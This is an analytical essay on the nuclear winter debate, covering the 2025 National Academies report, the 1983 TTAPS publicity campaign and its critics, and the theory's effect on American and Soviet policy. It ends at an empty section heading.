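Congress requested the 2025 National Academies report in its defence law for 2021. The committee first examined classified work on the smoke from nuclear explosions, then reviewed the public research. Its instructions left out radioactive fallout.

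The four scenarios are meant to give future modellers common starting points: 2,000 warheads in a large war between major powers, 400 in a moderate one, 150 in a regional war, and a single detonation. They are much smaller than the wars modelled in the 1980s, when the Academies' committee assumed about 25,000 explosions. The new report assumes that a country would use about half of its weapons and keep the rest in reserve.

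The National Academies committee judged scientists' ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust", but found much weaker knowledge of how a war would unfold, how cities would burn and how societies would react. According to the report's summary, nobody knows how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, how far modern firefighting would help, or what mixture of soot and paler organic particles a burning city would produce. The committee also criticised the habit of assuming a single height for the smoke, and asked researchers to test a range of heights, amounts and compositions. This criticism applies to most of the studies that found severe cooling.

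The committee correctly warned that uncertainty grows along the chain. The evidence therefore rules out less at both ends of the range, but this does not make a mild outcome more likely than a severe one. As Ross notes, the committee mostly avoided judging which studies were more credible. That was cautious, but it left readers without a rough idea of how bad the effects of each war would be, which Congress had most reason to ask about. The committee's main practical recommendation was for several groups to run the same cases in different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

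### Do the conclusions follow the employer?

Ross, a historian of science, offers another explanation for why university scientists and civilian laboratories mostly find severe effects while scientists in the nuclear weapons laboratories question them. A first strike makes little sense if its success would ruin the attacker's own harvests, and Ross argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that includes a first strike. He adds that these laboratories do not work with the university groups, and quotes Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos scientist whose answer to a committee member's question about soot turned to national security.

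The 2018 dispute fits this pattern well. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, helped pay for Reisner's study, and nearly every doubtful choice in it (the suburb, the dry air, the short run) reduced the amount of soot that reached the stratosphere. An important exception is the assumption that all burned carbon became soot, which increased the amount.

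Over a longer period the pattern is much less regular. Livermore scientists broadly supported the TTAPS result in August 1983, and Robert Malone's group, whose work lengthened the predicted nuclear winter, was at Los Alamos. The best-known case for a "nuclear autumn" came from NCAR, a civilian centre. Livermore's 2020 study, which the same nuclear agency sponsored, found that the cooling would be about as large as Robock's if enough fuel burned. Ross does not discuss that study, and Reisner's is the only recent laboratory paper on climate in his notes. The laboratories also had some contact with other scientists. Hess reports that Reisner gave a seminar at NCAR in November 2019 and asked for help in reducing the uncertainties.

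The university groups have commitments of their own. Robock and Toon have campaigned for years for smaller nuclear arsenals, and their 2007 papers call for further reductions. The Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation interested in global catastrophes, funded research by Bardeen, Toon and colleagues, according to their 2019 slides. Scouras and colleagues, who work at a laboratory with close ties to the US military, attribute a large share of the recent work on oceans, food and the economy to this grant, but they call the science unresolved and recommend more research.

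An employer can influence which questions researchers ask and which assumptions they make first. The reluctance of Los Alamos to simulate a fire in a foreign city is a clear example. But a study's funding doesn't tell us how much fuel there is in Lahore, and Ross himself accepts that criticism of the university groups can be sound. His argument is a good reason to check the assumptions of both sides, but it gives little basis for choosing between their results.

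### The science in 2026

Recent research has paid more attention to ozone. The TTAPS group had expected nitrogen oxides from the fireballs to damage the ozone layer. *Massive global ozone loss predicted following regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2008) drew attention to the soot from city fires. In the later study by Mills, soot heated the upper stratosphere by more than 80 °C, which sped up the reactions that destroy ozone. Ozone over populated areas fell by 20 to 50%.

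At a conference in Vienna in May 2026, Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented simulations that included the organic particles in smoke as well as the soot. According to *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026), her team compared 5 Tg of soot from a war in South Asia with 16 Tg from a war between the United States and Russia. The smaller amount did more damage to the ozone layer because rising air in the tropics carried it higher and it stayed up longer. Ultraviolet light at the ground increased by up to 30% even in the tropics, so crops could suffer after the temperature began to recover.

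Where a war is fought may therefore matter as much as its size. However, 16 Tg is about a tenth of the soot in the large American–Russian simulations, so Zhuo's comparison does not show that a regional war would be worse than a full-scale one. The comparison also starts with 5 Tg of soot, the amount in dispute. If Reisner's group is right that most of the soot stays low and rains out, most of the ozone would survive.

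Scientists have done much less work on the fires. In CISAC's announcement of his October 2026 lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Toon lists what would help: satellite measurements of building types and volumes to estimate fuel, aircraft flights through wildfire smoke, and measurements of the smoke from burning buildings, which do not yet exist. No American federal agency had set up a research programme more than a year after the National Academies asked several to do so.

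Other work has focused on bringing existing knowledge to governments. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from an international organisation of scientists concerned with weapons, came out on 3 November. It grew out of a one-day workshop in Stockholm in June, where scientists, lawyers and officials discussed the consequences of nuclear war, especially for the Nordic countries.

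The United Nations has appointed an Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, which is due to report in 2027. Its study will be the UN's first on the subject since 1988 and will cover physical effects and social consequences, from local to global. Ross reports that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study and that the United States abstained. The panel can bring in scientists from outside the American dispute, but it will face the same gap in the evidence unless someone measures how modern buildings burn.

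## How the finding was publicised and what critics objected to

In 1983 nobody had measured how a modern city burns, yet the public first heard of nuclear winter as a finding that scientists in several countries had already checked. Documents from that year show who had read the work by which date, and they support some of the critics' complaints much better than others.

### From a closed meeting to a Sunday supplement

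The *Ambio* issue with Crutzen and Birks's paper also led to a publicity campaign, according to Russell Seitz's Wall Street Journal article *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (1986). Seitz was a visiting scholar at Harvard and one of the theory's fiercest critics. He wrote that Russell Peterson, president of the Audubon Society, an American conservation group, sent the issue to Robert Scrivner of the Rockefeller Family Fund, who brought together foundations and scientific groups that leaned towards disarmament.

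From 22 to 26 April 1983, almost 100 scientists met at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One workshop examined the climate calculations and another the effects on living things. Myers (1984), in *The Long-term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War*, reports that about a dozen participants came from other countries, including the Soviet Union, and that the papers were reviewed and revised further over the summer. Myers co-wrote the biology paper, so he was not a neutral witness.

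The organisers said they kept reporters out to avoid sensationalism and premature disclosure. Most of the participants Seitz later interviewed did not describe the reception as cordial or unanimous. One of them, Kosta Tsipis of MIT, recalled a Soviet scientist telling the modellers they were "playing with toys". According to Seitz, the organisers recorded the meeting but Sagan refused to release the transcript, which would have shown how much the participants disagreed.

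The organisers also hired a public relations firm, Porter & Novelli, that April. Maccabee's article for the magazine Reason, *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?* (1985), draws on an interview with the firm's chairman, Jack Porter, who described the campaign and said it cost $100,000. The firm tried to place the story with *Parade* and the *Phil Donahue Show*. Porter at first saw the American invasion of Grenada, days before the Washington conference, as competition for attention. But the military restricted reporting there, and he thought journalists came home in need of another story. Seitz says the organisers paid an $80,000 retainer before the review meeting began. Maccabee gives only the month the firm was hired, so his article does not confirm that order.

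Sagan became the public face of the work partly because Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at a NASA research centre whose director was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration. According to Smithsonian magazine, Pollack called Sagan, who persuaded the director to drop his objections. David Grinspoon, who knew all five authors, says that Sagan contributed little of the science.

| Date | Event | Who had examined the work by then |
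|---|---|---|
| 22–26 April 1983 | Closed workshops in Cambridge | Almost 100 invited scientists, about 40 of them biologists |
| Summer 1983 | Revision of the drafts | Further readers, including the Livermore laboratory |
| 30 October | *Parade* article | Invited readers, while the public had no paper to consult |
| 31 October and 1 November | Washington conference | The same readers |
| 23 December | Both papers in *Science* | The journal's referees as well |
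| Winter 1983–84 | *Foreign Affairs* article | For the policy argument, 34 people whom Sagan thanked for discussions or reviews |

Sagan told *Parade* readers that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results. The April meeting and the summer's reviews make that number plausible, but the biologists were there mainly to work out the effects of the cold and dark, not to check the climate model. Seitz was wrong to charge that the closed meeting replaced ordinary peer review, and he contradicts the charge himself by writing that one of the biologists' sentences failed peer review at *Science*.

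His complaint about the data was stronger. *Parade* readers had to wait eight weeks for the paper, which still listed 136 pages of supporting detail only as "in preparation". Even in December, therefore, outsiders could not check all of the numbers behind the conclusions.

The Washington conference was openly for the press, and Myers called it a "media conference". Its climax was a 90-minute television link with scientists in Moscow, who said they had reached very similar conclusions. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader was struck by the number of television cameras. In *'The Dark Nuclear Winter'*, he adds that many in the audience did not return for the second day, when panels presented the details.

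### The same results in three publications

Sagan described the results in *Parade* and *Foreign Affairs*. He also co-authored both papers in *Science*, the TTAPS paper on climate and Ehrlich and colleagues' paper on biology, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983). The wording varied a good deal across the four publications.

| Subject | *Parade* | *Foreign Affairs* | *Science* |
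|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megatons on cities | "almost as severe" as the 5,000-megaton war | "devastating climatic consequences, provided cities are targeted" | The threshold "may be very low" |
| Human extinction | "a real possibility" | "a real danger" | "cannot be excluded" |
| Uncertainty | "arguments on points of detail" | Not "assured prognostications" | "necessarily imprecise" |
| Temperature on land | −25 °C in the baseline war | Curves for five wars | −15 to −25 °C in many large wars |

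*Parade* presented the 100-megaton result most confidently and left out the higher smoke figure behind it, which appears in a note in *Foreign Affairs*. *Parade* readers could not have known that the small war looked so dangerous because of a change in the smoke figure as well as the choice of targets.

The wording on extinction differs more in meaning, because "cannot be excluded" only leaves the possibility open, while "a real danger" suggests there is evidence that everyone might die. Turco said in 1990 that he had never believed nuclear winter alone could wipe out humanity, and described the idea as speculation by others, including Sagan.

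*Foreign Affairs* also contains a stronger statement about extinction in general, which Sagan quoted from the biology paper while it was still in press. It says that almost any realistic nuclear war between the superpowers was "likely" to cause an extinction at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Seitz pointed out that the sentence never appeared in *Science*. Myers quotes the same words and attributes them to the paper's own summary, so Sagan did not invent them. The published abstract says only that the extinction of a large fraction of species "seems possible", and *Could wildlife survive a nuclear winter?*, a conservation journal's summary of the two papers, is similarly cautious. Readers of *Foreign Affairs* therefore saw a claim that the authors had softened or dropped before publication.

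Sagan discussed uncertainty in *Parade*, but argued that the unknowns would mostly make nuclear war worse. He noted that in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about twice the expected force and dropped fallout on an inhabited island, and that scientists later discovered by chance that nuclear explosions could damage the ozone layer. From such cases he inferred that further harmful effects were "even likely". The examples are real, but he picked surprises that made nuclear weapons look worse. A fair test would also count the predictions that proved too gloomy. His *Foreign Affairs* article was more candid because it mentioned that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30%.

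### Sagan's case for cutting the arsenals

Sagan opened his *Foreign Affairs* article by arguing that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about less important matters, a standard critics later used against him. As evidence he offered the TTAPS calculations, half a dozen others that agreed with them, and the judgement of the scientists who had reviewed the work. He also wrote that a National Academy of Sciences panel had reached similar conclusions. He apparently meant the committee that finished its report only in December 1984, so readers could not yet see the report, which turned out to be more cautious than he had suggested.

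His argument for disarmament can be set out in six steps:

1. Severe climatic effects begin at a rough threshold. For the weapons of 1983, Sagan put it at 500 to 2,000 warheads.
2. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the kind designed to reach each other's homeland. This was 9 to 36 times the threshold.
3. A war above the threshold might end the human species. If humanity would otherwise last ten million years, some 500 trillion people would never be born, so the loss would be about a million times greater than in a war that killed hundreds of millions.
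4. With so much at stake, it is wise to plan for the worst unless its probability is extremely small.
5. Leaders and machines are fallible, so no policy can guarantee that a large arsenal will never be used.
6. About a thousand warheads would still deter an attack, because governments had publicly described arsenals of that order as sufficient in the 1950s and 1960s.

He concluded that the world should cut its arsenals by more than 90%, to below the threshold. The superpowers could reach that level by 2000 if they made the deepest cuts then under discussion, while a slower plan in Congress would take until about 2020.

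Sagan rejected other responses. Shelters would not protect countries outside the war. By optimistic estimates, a missile defence would let through 5 to 30% of warheads, or at least 900 of 18,000. Nobody could verify a treaty against targeting cities, because a crew could change a missile's target within an hour. Small, accurate warheads that burrow before they explode would cause fewer fires, but they would be ideal for a surprise attack.

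A surprise attack was central to his case. An attacker would need 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, more than the threshold, to destroy the other side's missiles and bases. The smoke would then ruin the attacker's own country, even if the victim never fired back.

The threshold was the weakest step in the argument. Its lower end depended on the poorly supported 100-megaton case, and the number of warheads is a poor guide to how much smoke they would produce. Sagan acknowledged that the threshold depended on the weapons and targets, but thought a prudent government should assume a value below the bottom of the range. He also conceded that small arsenals carry their own danger, because one side might destroy nearly all the other's silos without crossing the threshold. He proposed that both sides keep some weapons that no attack could reach.

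The argument from future generations depends on a real chance of extinction, and the evidence for that was poor. But the warning about a surprise attack holds if harvests fail in the attacker's own country, and the milder models of 1986 still predicted enough summer cooling to damage farming badly. The warning therefore remained valid after the later research, though only for a war that burned a lot of fuel in the growing season.

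### Was the physics weak?

Later models partly confirmed Fred Singer's objection about the heat that smoke sends back to the ground. Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb and supported Reagan's missile defence plan, doubted that smoke could stay in the lower atmosphere for weeks or months, because he expected rain to remove it. In Maccabee's summary of his argument, the TTAPS baseline put 225 million tonnes of smoke into an atmosphere that held about 10,000 times as much water, and that water falls as rain and is replaced about once a week.

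Sagan had already answered in *Foreign Affairs* that sun-heated smoke would last longer than the TTAPS group had assumed. The group returned to the subject in *Nature* in 1985 with *Ozone, dust, smoke and humidity in nuclear winter*. The Los Alamos simulations of 1986 supported the group's claim for large amounts of smoke in summer, but Teller's objection was still reasonable for small amounts and for winter.

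Maccabee noted that fires and chimneys already produce about as much smoke each year as the baseline war would. But smoke in the lower atmosphere lasts only about ten days, so 225 million tonnes a year would keep only about 6 million tonnes in the air at any time. He also argued that the Tambora eruption of 1815 had put about 200 million tonnes of particles into the stratosphere and cooled the Northern Hemisphere by less than a degree, but these were pale particles rather than soot. Neither comparison comes close to refuting the theory, though his complaint that the model spread the smoke evenly was much stronger.

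### Worst cases presented as typical

Seitz charged that the group had chosen values near the worst end of the range for dozens of uncertain quantities. He compared the result to 40 coin tosses all coming up heads, and said the odds were close to those of a royal flush. The odds of 40 heads are about one in 1.1 trillion, and those of a royal flush one in 650,000, so he was wrong by a factor of more than a million. The analogy is also misleading, because if a city holds half the expected fuel, the smoke estimate falls by half, not to zero, and a high guess for one quantity can offset a low guess for another.

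The TTAPS group had addressed this objection in the study's design by using the values it considered most probable in its "nominal" wars, including the baseline. SCOPE later treated worst-case and most-probable analyses as separate methods, both useful when uncertainties are large. Readers need to know which method an author has used.

The charge fits the biology paper better than the climate paper. According to Maccabee, Ehrlich's group based its biological projections on a "severe" war of 10,000 megatons, in which firestorms carried 30% of the soot into the stratosphere. The famous line about human extinction therefore came from a paper that used one of the most pessimistic cases. *Parade*, however, mentioned extinction at the end of an account of the baseline war.

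Speakers could also drop the distinction altogether. Maccabee quotes Ehrlich as telling the Washington conference that there was "simply no question" that a nuclear war of any size would be catastrophic in the long term. The TTAPS group had not found this, and Sagan's threshold implies that some nuclear wars would be too small to cause a climatic catastrophe.

Maccabee also thought military planners would probably spare cities and aim at weapons. Neither he nor Sagan could know how a war would be fought, but a decision not to target cities would not prevent fires around an airfield in a suburb.

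### Publicity before publication

Maccabee thought that paying for publicity before *Science* had printed the paper was very unusual and harmful to honest inquiry. Seitz quotes Sagan's defence from late 1983 that peer review was "essential" and that the group had delayed publication because of it. That is true of the months before October, but it does not explain why the article in *Parade* had to appear before December.

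The harshest quotation comes from George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who called nuclear winter the worst "misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". Seitz printed it in 1986 without a date or a source. It is probably genuine, because Rathjens made a similar criticism in the New York Times in 1990, dismissing "all the hype about a lot of freezing". He also chaired the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, so he was unlikely to be defending the arms race.

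Another often-repeated criticism is that research on nuclear winter had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Seitz wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the journal *Nature* had "pronounced" this, which sounds like an editorial verdict. His later web page, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, attributes the line to Kerry Emanuel, a climatologist at MIT. The criticism is serious, but it was one scientist's opinion. It also concerned the research itself, so it is not direct evidence that the early publicity was wrong.

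Seitz also collected private remarks. He quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson as calling TTAPS "an absolutely atrocious piece of science" and Victor Weisskopf of MIT as calling the science "terrible", but cited no publication for either. Neither physicist, as quoted, specified which step he thought was wrong. Sagan had thanked both men in *Foreign Affairs*, along with Rathjens and Teller, for discussions or reviews of a draft. He had therefore consulted people who were likely to object, though his thanks do not imply that they agreed with him.

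The physicist Jonathan Katz had served on the National Research Council committee. When Sagan presented its report as support for TTAPS, Katz wrote to the New York Times that the report had stressed "very large uncertainties" and that the problem "does not need partisans claiming that it is settled."

Some reporting errors made the theory look better. The TTAPS abstract says that land temperatures could *reach* −15 to −25 °C. Both the New York Times in 1990 and Smithsonian magazine in 2017 reported this as a *drop* of 15 to 25 °C. From an average of about 15 °C, the true drop would be 30 to 40 °C. When the group lowered its estimate in 1990 to a drop of 10 to 20 °C, the newspaper's error made the reduction look much smaller than it was. Smithsonian also joined a sentence from the TTAPS paper to the line about human extinction, which Sagan had quoted from the biology paper.

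### Science bent to disarmament

The most political objection was that the researchers had started with the goal of disarmament and then looked for physics to support it. Seitz wrote that peace activists in 1982 wanted something new to dramatise the horror of nuclear war, and that politics had "subliminally skewed" the model. Maccabee counted the theory among a long series of environmental scares that he thought activists had used to win support for more government control.

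Turco answered Seitz and Rathjens in 1990 by calling them "nonspecialists with political axes to grind". This was a poor reply to Rathjens, who had run a standard model with a lower smoke estimate and found cooling of about 9 °C. A better answer is that Turco's model came from earlier work on Mars and volcanoes, and that scientists at a nuclear weapons laboratory had found substantial cooling in the same summer.

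The critics also had political commitments. Maccabee had been president of Doctors for Disaster Preparedness and argued for more civil defence, which Sagan called useless in his article. Teller wanted a missile defence that Sagan said could not prevent the catastrophe. But Maccabee also called the TTAPS study a "brilliant tour-de-force", considered nuclear winter possible though highly improbable, and asked for better models and data. Political sympathies can explain why people on both sides chose this subject and spoke so loudly about it, but they are not evidence on physical questions such as whether 1% or 3% of a burning city turns into smoke.

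### Candour and public effect

The best-known account of the conflict Sagan faced comes from a 1989 *Discover* interview about global warming with Stephen Schneider, the climate scientist who helped make the case for "nuclear autumn". Schneider said that scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and qualification. But scientists who also want to make the world safer need public support, and therefore news coverage, which they are more likely to get with frightening scenarios and simple statements that mention few doubts. He said each scientist has to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that this meant being both. People who quote him as an advocate of exaggeration often leave out that hope.

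Sagan left the 30% correction for winds out of his *Parade* article, though he included it in *Foreign Affairs*, which had a smaller and more expert readership. Mentioning it in *Parade* would have weakened his warning very little, since 30 °C of cooling is still a disaster. Leaving it out made the later corrections look like a defeat. When the TTAPS group revised its figures in 1990, Turco said that the basic physics had proved correct and only the size of the effects had changed, but the New York Times reported in its headline that the theorists had pulled back. Schneider told the newspaper that he would still call the result "nuclear fall", but that the group's numbers had more or less converged with his own.

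### Did the critics manufacture the doubt?

In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that supporters of Reagan's missile defence plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative, "decided to attack the messenger". The supporters had a clear motive, because nuclear winter implied that stopping most missiles would not be enough. According to Smithsonian magazine, a small group of physicists and astronomers founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to support the plan. Led by Robert Jastrow, a well-known science writer, the institute pressed news organisations to balance critical reports with favourable ones, and it later used the same methods against climate science.

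Lawrence Badash records in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* that critics also faulted Sagan for "strutting around on the TV screen", and that the conservative columnist William F. Buckley joked that Sagan was arrogant enough to be mistaken for Buckley himself. Some of the hostility to the paper was therefore about Sagan's manner, even though he was not its lead author. Paul Rubinson, another historian, objects to treating nuclear winter as merely a political movement. He argues that it influenced the American debate about nuclear weapons despite the quarrels over the science, and that it also mattered to people in the Soviet Union.

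Oreskes and Conway's explanation fits the Marshall Institute well and Teller reasonably well, but not Rathjens, who led an arms control group, or Thompson and Schneider, who still expected serious damage to harvests. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, argued in 1984 that nuclear winter was not yet established and that discussion of its consequences should wait until scientists understood the assumptions better. Such doubts came from real gaps in the 1983 calculation, and the TTAPS group later accepted some of the corrections. The campaign for missile defence gave the doubts a larger audience and a more hostile tone.

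## What government records show about its effect on policy

Carl Sagan wanted the superpowers to give up most of their nuclear weapons, while the Reagan administration wanted to build a missile defence. Both said nuclear winter supported their plans, so a politician's mention of the theory is poor evidence that it changed policy.

The best evidence that nuclear winter affected policy would be a record showing that it led officials to change what they had already intended for a war plan, an arsenal or a treaty. Hearings and studies show only that officials thought the subject worth asking about. Speeches are weaker evidence, because leaders often cite new findings to support old decisions. By this standard, American records show a lot of interest but no clear change of policy, and Soviet records are harder to interpret.

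### Hearings and research money in Washington

In September 1982, more than a year before the TTAPS paper, Congress held a hearing in response to Crutzen and Birks's paper. Scouras and colleagues report that Sagan, other researchers and their critics testified several times in 1984 and 1985. The last hearings they list were before the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 1985. Congress also ordered the secretary of defense to report on what the theory meant for policy, asked him to redo the report in 1986, and passed a law requiring talks with the Soviet Union about joint studies.

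Some Pentagon officials took the theory seriously. According to the National Security Archive, the defense secretary's adviser on nuclear weapons said that his department and scientists in general ought to be "a bit chagrined" at having overlooked smoke. The Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons for the Pentagon, was already paying for research. Lunn's briefing slides from February 1984, *Global Effects of Nuclear War*, listed "very large uncertainties" but also a "serious potential for severe consequences". The Archive quotes the phrase "atmospheric trauma" as a conclusion of the briefing, but it is only a label on one of the diagrams.

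The projects on Lunn's list for that year cost $885,000. About 30% of this went to contractors who studied the policy implications and the Soviet view of the subject, and only $40,000 went to Los Alamos for work on how smoke would spread around the globe.

Funding for nuclear winter research grew but stayed small. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the total at $3.5 million in fiscal 1985 and $5.5 million in 1986. An interagency committee had considered spending $50 million over five years, or about $10 million a year, but the agencies cut this to a few million dollars of new money and promised nothing after that. The GAO annoyed the White House science office by describing the theory as plausible and writing openly about the funding troubles.

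### Weinberger's answer to Congress

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, gave the administration's official position in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985). He accepted that smoke from a major nuclear war could cool the ground, but wrote that nobody could predict by how much, even roughly. He added that even the milder effects might threaten survival on a scale similar to the war's other horrors. He nevertheless concluded that American policy on deterrence, arms control and missile defence remained "fundamentally sound".

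To illustrate the uncertainty, he cited research for the Pentagon that found 30 to 300 times less smoke from burning countryside than TTAPS had assumed. This was a serious objection, but most of the smoke in the TTAPS baseline came from cities, and he gave no comparable figure for them.

Weinberger also argued that American policy was already reducing the danger. Over about 20 years, the United States had cut the number of its nuclear weapons by some 30% and their total explosive power by nearly three-quarters. More accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with smaller explosions. But he acknowledged that these policies began before anyone was investigating the effects on climate, so nuclear winter research cannot have caused them.

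He mentioned other measures, including new targeting options and burrowing warheads, but thought too little was known to choose among them. Exploding bombs closer to the ground, for example, might start fewer fires but would produce more radioactive fallout. The civil defence agency likewise told him that changing its plans would be impractical until the science improved.

The Palomar Corporation, one of the contractors on Lunn's list, soon challenged those plans. In 1985 it warned the Pentagon that evacuating cities to the countryside "would not necessarily enhance long-term prospects for survival", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Its advice did not represent official policy. Chester, Perry and Hobbs (1988), working for the civil defence agency, were more reassuring in *Nuclear Winter: Implications for Civil Defense*. They calculated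 that both superpowers always had at least a year's food in reserve, though distributing it in a war-damaged country would be very difficult.

A government committee on radiation research also sponsored a review in 1988 of SCOPE's volume on farming and food. The review panel considered SCOPE's methods sound but did not check the data or endorse the conclusions. It thought SCOPE had paid too little attention to destroyed dams, which would leave farmland without irrigation, and to the collapse of the networks that process and distribute food. Both would happen in a nuclear war even if the climate did not change. The National Security Archive describes the reviewers as finding that SCOPE had, if anything, understated the damage, which makes the review sound more like an endorsement of nuclear winter than it was.

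### One finding, four policies

| Policy | Supporters | Argument from nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|
| Deep cuts in arsenals | Sagan, Soviet officials | With few enough weapons, no war could ruin the climate |
| A strong nuclear deterrent | Weinberger | The worse a war would be, the more important it is to deter one |
| Missile defence | Reagan, Weinberger | A warhead destroyed in flight burns no city |
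| More accurate, less powerful weapons | Weinberger | Smaller explosions start fewer fires |

Scouras and colleagues observe that people on all sides used nuclear winter to support convictions they already held. Their arguments were not equally good. Weinberger's case for deterrence would apply equally to any terrible consequence of war, so it gave the Pentagon no reason to do anything differently. He used the same reasoning to oppose a freeze on new weapons, saying a freeze would stop the trend towards less destructive ones.

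Weinberger also claimed that even a simple missile defence might limit the damage to the atmosphere more than any arms cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon. But a shield over the United States would not stop American warheads from setting fire to Soviet cities, and winds would carry the smoke around the hemisphere. Three months earlier, American intelligence analysts had concluded that a Soviet defence against nuclear winter would have to be much more extensive than one that protected only military forces, because it would also have to keep cities from burning.

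### What Soviet leaders believed

The official Soviet position was that scientists had proved nuclear winter and that its effects would be catastrophic. Soviet publications went much further than TTAPS. In April 1984 Aleksandrov, who had helped to run the first three-dimensional model, told a Soviet press agency that a nuclear war of any size would either wipe out humanity or reduce it to below a prehistoric level.

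*The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment the CIA wrote with other American intelligence agencies, examined whether the Soviet leadership believed in nuclear winter. Its analysts relied mainly on scientists and diplomats, and also interviewed a Soviet scientist who had defected. Yevgeny Velikhov, who directed the Soviet research, had reportedly briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and a former chief of the general staff. The assessment described these men's private views as "not known".

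The analysts did not expect the research alone to change Soviet nuclear weapons policy, because the evidence was not yet convincing and the United States was not changing its own weapons programmes in response. Soviet plans for a nuclear war relied on massive strikes, if possible before the enemy's, and nuclear winter would make such strikes suicidal even if every bomb fell on American soil. The CIA thought Soviet officials would therefore demand exceptionally strong proof. It suggested watching for larger emergency food stocks, because a government that took nuclear winter seriously would have to plan for about a year of survival instead of 30 days.

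The CIA had a low opinion of the Soviet research. Aleksandrov's group ran an American climate model on a computer that needed 40 hours for a calculation that a Cray-1, an American supercomputer, could do in about eight minutes. The group also assumed the equivalent of about 700 million tonnes of smoke, at least twice as much as TTAPS, partly because it treated dust as if it absorbed light like smoke. Soviet scientists admitted such errors privately but repeated the results in public. These problems weaken Sagan's claim that scientists in Moscow had independently confirmed the finding. The CIA's analysts did acknowledge that some Western scientists considered the Soviet work original and useful.

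The Soviet government found the theory useful abroad, and its foreign broadcasts and press releases discussed nuclear winter about once a week in the autumn of 1984. They usually blamed the United States for the arms race. Soviet media did not mention that Moscow opposed deep cuts in long-range weapons. Vladimir Aleksandrov, a Soviet scientist who modelled nuclear winter, disappeared in Madrid in March 1985, and nobody has established what happened to him.

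All this is good evidence that the Soviet government used nuclear winter as propaganda, but its leaders could also have believed in it. The CIA finished its assessment three months before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, so we can learn very little from it about him, and his decisions mattered most.

### Did it help to end the arms race?

The best evidence that nuclear winter research affected policy is Gorbachev's testimony. In a 2000 interview with the online magazine Salon, he recalled that Russian and American models had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be to life on Earth, and said that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us". But he was speaking more than a decade after the events, when he led an environmental organisation, and he did not name a decision that the research had changed.

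The evidence that nuclear winter influenced Reagan's policy is weaker. In February 1985 he mentioned the Tambora eruption and asked what a nuclear war would do if a single volcano could do so much. He seems to have found the theory plausible. But he had announced his missile defence plan in March 1983, seven months before Sagan's article in *Parade*, and later used nuclear winter to justify the plan.

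People also cite Reagan's diary, which shows that a vivid film about nuclear war affected his mood, but not that nuclear winter affected his policy. On 10 October 1983, after watching an advance copy of *The Day After*, he wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. His administration already held that view. The film is about blast, fire and fallout in Kansas, and he wrote the entry almost three weeks before the *Parade* article appeared.

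The treaties do not look like a response to nuclear winter either. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed a whole class of weapons but only a small part of the two arsenals. The 1991 START treaty allowed each side 6,000 long-range warheads by its counting rules, a combined total at least six times Sagan's threshold. Nuclear winter may still have had some influence, since leaders who feared it might have settled for what they could negotiate.

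Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s. This is a fair summary, but they reviewed selected policy papers and did not search for classified ones, so their finding is not evidence that it had no effect. The intelligence record is also inconclusive. The CIA (1986) judged in April that economic problems alone would not lead Moscow to make substantial concessions on arms control. Twenty months later, the Soviet Union signed the intermediate-range treaty, under which it destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. American analysts had underestimated how much Gorbachev was willing to concede, and they may also have missed some of his reasons.

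Warnings of nuclear winter probably made Gorbachev somewhat more determined to reduce nuclear arms, which he already wanted to do for other reasons. The claim that they ended the arms race goes far beyond the evidence.

### Why official interest faded

Scouras and colleagues consider four explanations for the loss of interest and give most weight to the end of the Cold War. Once a large nuclear war seemed unlikely, governments had less reason to pay for studies of its effects. This explains well why research nearly stopped in the 1990s, but not the earlier decline, which was already well under way before the Berlin Wall came down in 1989.

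They also point to Sagan's remedy, which required every nuclear power to disarm almost completely and which officials regarded as impossible or dangerous. But governments could have stored more food or chosen less flammable targets without anyone else's agreement. Scouras and colleagues list such measures themselves, though they doubt that changing targets would achieve much. The difficulty of disarmament therefore helps explain why officials disliked Sagan's proposal, but it is a weaker explanation for why they did so little else.

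The mixture of science and politics gave officials an excuse to ignore the results. *Nuclear Winter: Implications for US and Soviet Nuclear Strategy*, an early paper from RAND, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, had warned that the political atmosphere might prevent sober discussion of policy. But the politics were most heated between 1983 and 1986, when Congress held its hearings and research funding was growing. The dispute damaged the theory's reputation but also kept people interested in it.

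Weinberger cited scientific uncertainty as a reason both to pay for more research and to leave policy alone. By the late 1980s the models had improved but still disagreed, and officials could expect several more years of expensive work without a clear answer. That prospect, along with milder temperature estimates and better relations with Moscow, is probably the best explanation for the decline before 1989. The end of the Cold War then removed the remaining urgency.

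### Why interest stayed low after 2007

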